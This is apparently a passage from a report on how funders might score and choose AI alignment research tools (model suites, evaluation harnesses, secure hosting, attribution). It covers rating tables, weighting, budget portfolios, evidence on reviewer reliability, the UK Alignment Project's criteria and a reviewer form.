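The table rates the main proposals from the three kinds of tool. The reuse rating is the effective number of Open Philanthropy's five clusters that use or would use the tool, and the robustness rating is the expected number of useful years in a five-year award. For validity and spillover, 1 means a proposal barely passes the gate and 5 means it passes by a wide margin. The table omits benchmarks because each needs its own evidence.

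| Proposal | Gates | Reuse | Robustness | Validity | Low spillover | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model suite: small, for experiments | Passes, unless an existing suite will do | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Model suite: competitive open model | Fails on public need, for an alignment budget | | | | | |
| Harness: upkeep of an existing runner | Passes | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Harness: new runner | Fails on public need | | | | | |
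| Harness: secure hosting | Passes once outsiders have tested the isolation | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Attribution: shared set of retrained models | Passes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Attribution: online service | Fails on validity for now | | | | | |

All these ratings are judgements, though some have stronger evidence than others. The 5 for the retrained models is the safest, because retraining shows directly what attribution methods only predict. The reuse ratings come from published examples and users' statements, since nobody has done a full count. The robustness ratings are forecasts. The spillover ratings rely on the argument that companies already have equivalents or could easily afford them, which is plausible but unmeasured. A reasonable reviewer could change most of the ratings by a point, which is enough to break the tie for first place.

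### How the weights change the order

Adding the ratings without weights treats a point on every test as equally valuable, which few funders would accept. Asking people how important each test sounds is a poor way to set weights, because they will give a test called something like "safety" a high weight even when the options hardly differ on it. The Government Analysis Function recommends swing weighting, in which people judge how valuable it would be to move from the worst level to the best on each test.

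The next table shows how much the ranking can change when funders weight the tests differently. Each of three funders puts 70% of the weight on one test and 10% on each of the others. One is sceptical of present methods and favours robustness. Another wants quick results and favours reuse, because a tool with many users is likely to produce findings sooner.

| Proposal | Sceptic of present methods | Worried about spillover | Seeking quick results |
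|---|---|---|---|
| Small model suite | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Upkeep of a runner | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Secure hosting | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Retrained models | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

All three funders rank upkeep of a runner first or second, so they could agree to fund it without settling their differences. The funder worried about spillover ranks the small suite first, but the sceptic ranks it third and prefers secure hosting. The suite leads the first funder's ranking because it scores one point higher on the spillover test, which that funder weights heavily.

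Weights cannot represent the view that all tools for present models miss the core problem, because that view lowers every score equally.

### From a ranking to a portfolio

The scores leave out cost, which the Government Analysis Function advises keeping separate. It also reports that, when public spending is involved, British government policy allows this kind of scoring only for narrowing a long list of options to a shortlist. Officials must then compare costs with benefits or effectiveness before choosing from the shortlist.

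When a funder can buy several tools, it can rank them by benefit per dollar and work down the list until the money runs out. This method needs a measure of benefit on which zero means "not worth funding", and it can still waste money. Suppose the budget is $10 million. One tool costs $6 million and has a benefit of 9, and two others cost $5 million each and have a benefit of 7 each. The first has the best ratio, but buying it leaves $4 million, which isn't enough for either of the others. Buying the other two instead gives a total benefit of 14 rather than 9. With only a few proposals, the funder can avoid this problem by comparing every affordable combination.

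The same $10 million cannot fund all four proposals that passed the gates. Three years of upkeep for a collection of tests and its runner would cost roughly $1.4 million at Arcadia's rate, and the retrained models would cost $1.9 million. Funding these two and setting aside 10%, or $1 million, for neglected agendas leaves more than $5.5 million. That is enough for either the small suite at $5.2 million or secure hosting at a hypothetical $5 million, but not both.

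The retrained models belong in this portfolio despite their low total score, because the funder could use their results to decide whether to spend $19.5 million on an attribution service. Scoring each tool on its own leaves out the value of that information. The three funders disagree about whether to choose the suite or the hosting, but applying the public-need gate may settle it. If Olmicro already gives researchers what they need, the new suite fails the gate and the money should go to hosting.

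Tools also depend on one another. Attribution needs open models and their training data, and a hosting service needs a harness to run. A funder shouldn't promise an attribution service six years of support if the models it uses have funding for only two. Three tools built on one model are a less diverse portfolio than they appear, since all three lose value if that model becomes obsolete.

Proposals to the reserve for neglected agendas should have to pass the same gates as other proposals but should not be scored on reuse. If too few good ones arrive, the funder should carry the money over instead of lowering the standard.

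Every award should come with a review date and written conditions for stopping. For example, the funder could end an award if:

- fewer than two agendas outside the builders' own use the tool by the second review
- the team leaves a known measurement fault uncorrected for six months
- a company or foundation offers an equivalent on terms that outsiders can rely on

After a breach of isolation, the affected tests should stop at once until outside specialists have found the cause. In the other cases, the funder should still pay for an orderly closure.

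### How reliably reviewers score proposals

The funding decision depends on ratings from reviewers, who often disagree. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites a summary of seven earlier studies, in which agreement between reviewers ranged from 0.00 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Several of those studies covered only strong applications, such as the top 18%, which are harder to tell apart. Agreement was higher in data that covered the full range of applications. However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of European research proposals.

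Reviewers seem to have the most trouble telling applications apart near the funding line. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 US National Institutes of Health grants that found grants with worse review scores produced fewer citations and patents. A reanalysis found that this held only for the top 2% of scores. Among grants in the top 20%, the scores predicted success hardly better than guessing (0.54, where 0.5 is chance). Many agencies set their funding line between the top 10% and the top 20%. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project, or about one in eight, so its first cut fell in this range. Biomedical grants may be a poor guide to alignment research, and citations are an imperfect measure of success, but the finding is a reason to distrust small differences in score.

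Choosing reviewers more carefully may not help much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that most effects of the factors it studied, including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity, were small.

More reviewers would help. Suppose each rating has a typical error of 0.7 points, and tool A's true sum is one point higher than tool B's. A single reviewer would put them in the wrong order about 31% of the time, compared with about 19% for the average of three reviewers and 6% for the average of ten. *Applicants as reviewers* describes a foundation that got about ten reviews per proposal by having applicants review each other, then dropped the highest and lowest scores and averaged the rest. Alignment applicants could do the same, though they would be judging their rivals. Averaging also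 can't remove an error that all the reviewers share, so the reviewers should come from several research agendas.

*Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking* criticises funders for relying on simple averages and medians that ignore the uncertainty in the scores. A funder can instead report a range for each total and treat proposals with heavily overlapping ranges as tied. Ties can be broken by how well the proposals fit the portfolio, or by drawing lots.

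### The argument over formal criteria

The online post *What's wrong with grantmaking?* reports, based on conversations with grantmakers, that major AI safety funders don't seem to have an explicit strategy against which they evaluate proposals. It suggests that organisations such as Coefficient Giving and Longview should hire strategists and publish detailed project plans that applicants can offer to carry out. This is second-hand evidence, and a funder may have internal criteria that it doesn't publish. But applicants can't plan around criteria they haven't seen, and outsiders can't check whether the funder followed them.

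Defenders of informal judgement reply that a rubric gives false precision. A total of 15 looks exact even when it is the sum of four guesses, and the value of alignment work may be too uncertain to put in numbers. Applicants also learn to tailor their proposals to the rubric, and an unusual proposal may score badly because nobody foresaw it when writing the criteria.

The research on peer review supports the warning about precision, because much of the disagreement arose at funders that already used scores. Scores are still worth recording, since nobody could have measured the disagreement without them. A funder can keep most of the benefit by asking for a range and one sentence of evidence with each rating, and by letting the panel overrule the total if it explains why in writing. After a few years, the funder can check whether these overrides led to better decisions than the scores would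 have.

A public funder has another reason to write down its criteria. It spends other people's money, so rejected applicants and legislators can reasonably ask why it funded one tool over another.

### What the UK Alignment Project asks

The Alignment Project has published more about its decisions than the critics' complaint suggests. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, lists four factors in funding decisions: the amount requested and the reasons for it, the length of the project, the applicant's type of organisation, and its technical needs, including computing. These factors mostly determine the size and form of an award. The Project judges merit by its five screening criteria.

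AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that applications must pass all five criteria. But when an applicant asked which criteria were most decisive for the shortlist, AISI answered that it judges first-stage proposals "holistically". AISI gives no weights for the criteria, and each funder in the coalition may add its own scoring. Applicants who fail at the first stage get no individual feedback.

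AISI's rules suit research projects better than infrastructure. Under the innovation criterion, AISI asks for work that goes beyond incremental improvements, which would probably exclude maintaining a harness. It also won't pay for capital items meant mainly for use after the project ends. Applicants justify their need for the money in a budget statement of up to 200 words, which is the closest AISI comes to assessing additionality. None of the criteria covers reuse across agendas, changes of paradigm or capabilities spillover.

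Other parts of the process are worth copying. Applicants first submit a short proposal, with no more than 500 words each on the problem and the deliverables, so most of them don't waste time on a full application. An AISI researcher then helps each shortlisted team improve its proposal but doesn't sit on the panel that decides, so nobody judges a proposal they helped to write. A fund for tools could apply the gates at the first stage and the scores at the second.

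### A review form

Each reviewer fills in the form alone before any discussion. A proposal that fails one of steps 2 to 5 goes no further unless the applicant can fix the problem.

| Step | Question | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the reviewer compete with the applicant or work on the same agenda? | Any conflict, and the reviewer's own agenda |
| 2 | If the tool runs AI agents, have outsiders tested the isolation? | Fail if not |
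| 3 | How many of the tool's useful years would public money add? | Fail if under a quarter |
| 4 | Has the applicant supplied repeat runs and planted cases, or shown that a tool that measures nothing returns correct output? | Fail if not |
| 5 | Does the tool do net good across the funder's range for *w*? | Fail if at no value; restrict release if only at some |
| 6 | How many agendas use it, or would use it? (Skip for the reserve) | 1 to 5, with a range and one sentence of evidence |
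| 7 | How many years of a five-year award would be useful? | The same |
| 8 | How far does the evidence of validity go beyond the minimum? | The same |
| 9 | By how wide a margin does it pass on spillover? | The same |
| 10 | Could the other strengths really make up for the lowest rating? | Yes or no, with a reason |
| 11 | What would it cost over its whole life, including closure? | Total, and cost per additional year |
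| 12 | Which other tools does it need, and how long will they have funding? | Names and dates |
| 13 | When should the funder review it, and what should end the award? | A date and written conditions |
| 14 | Fund, fund a pilot, or reject? | A recommendation, with a reason if it departs from the scores |
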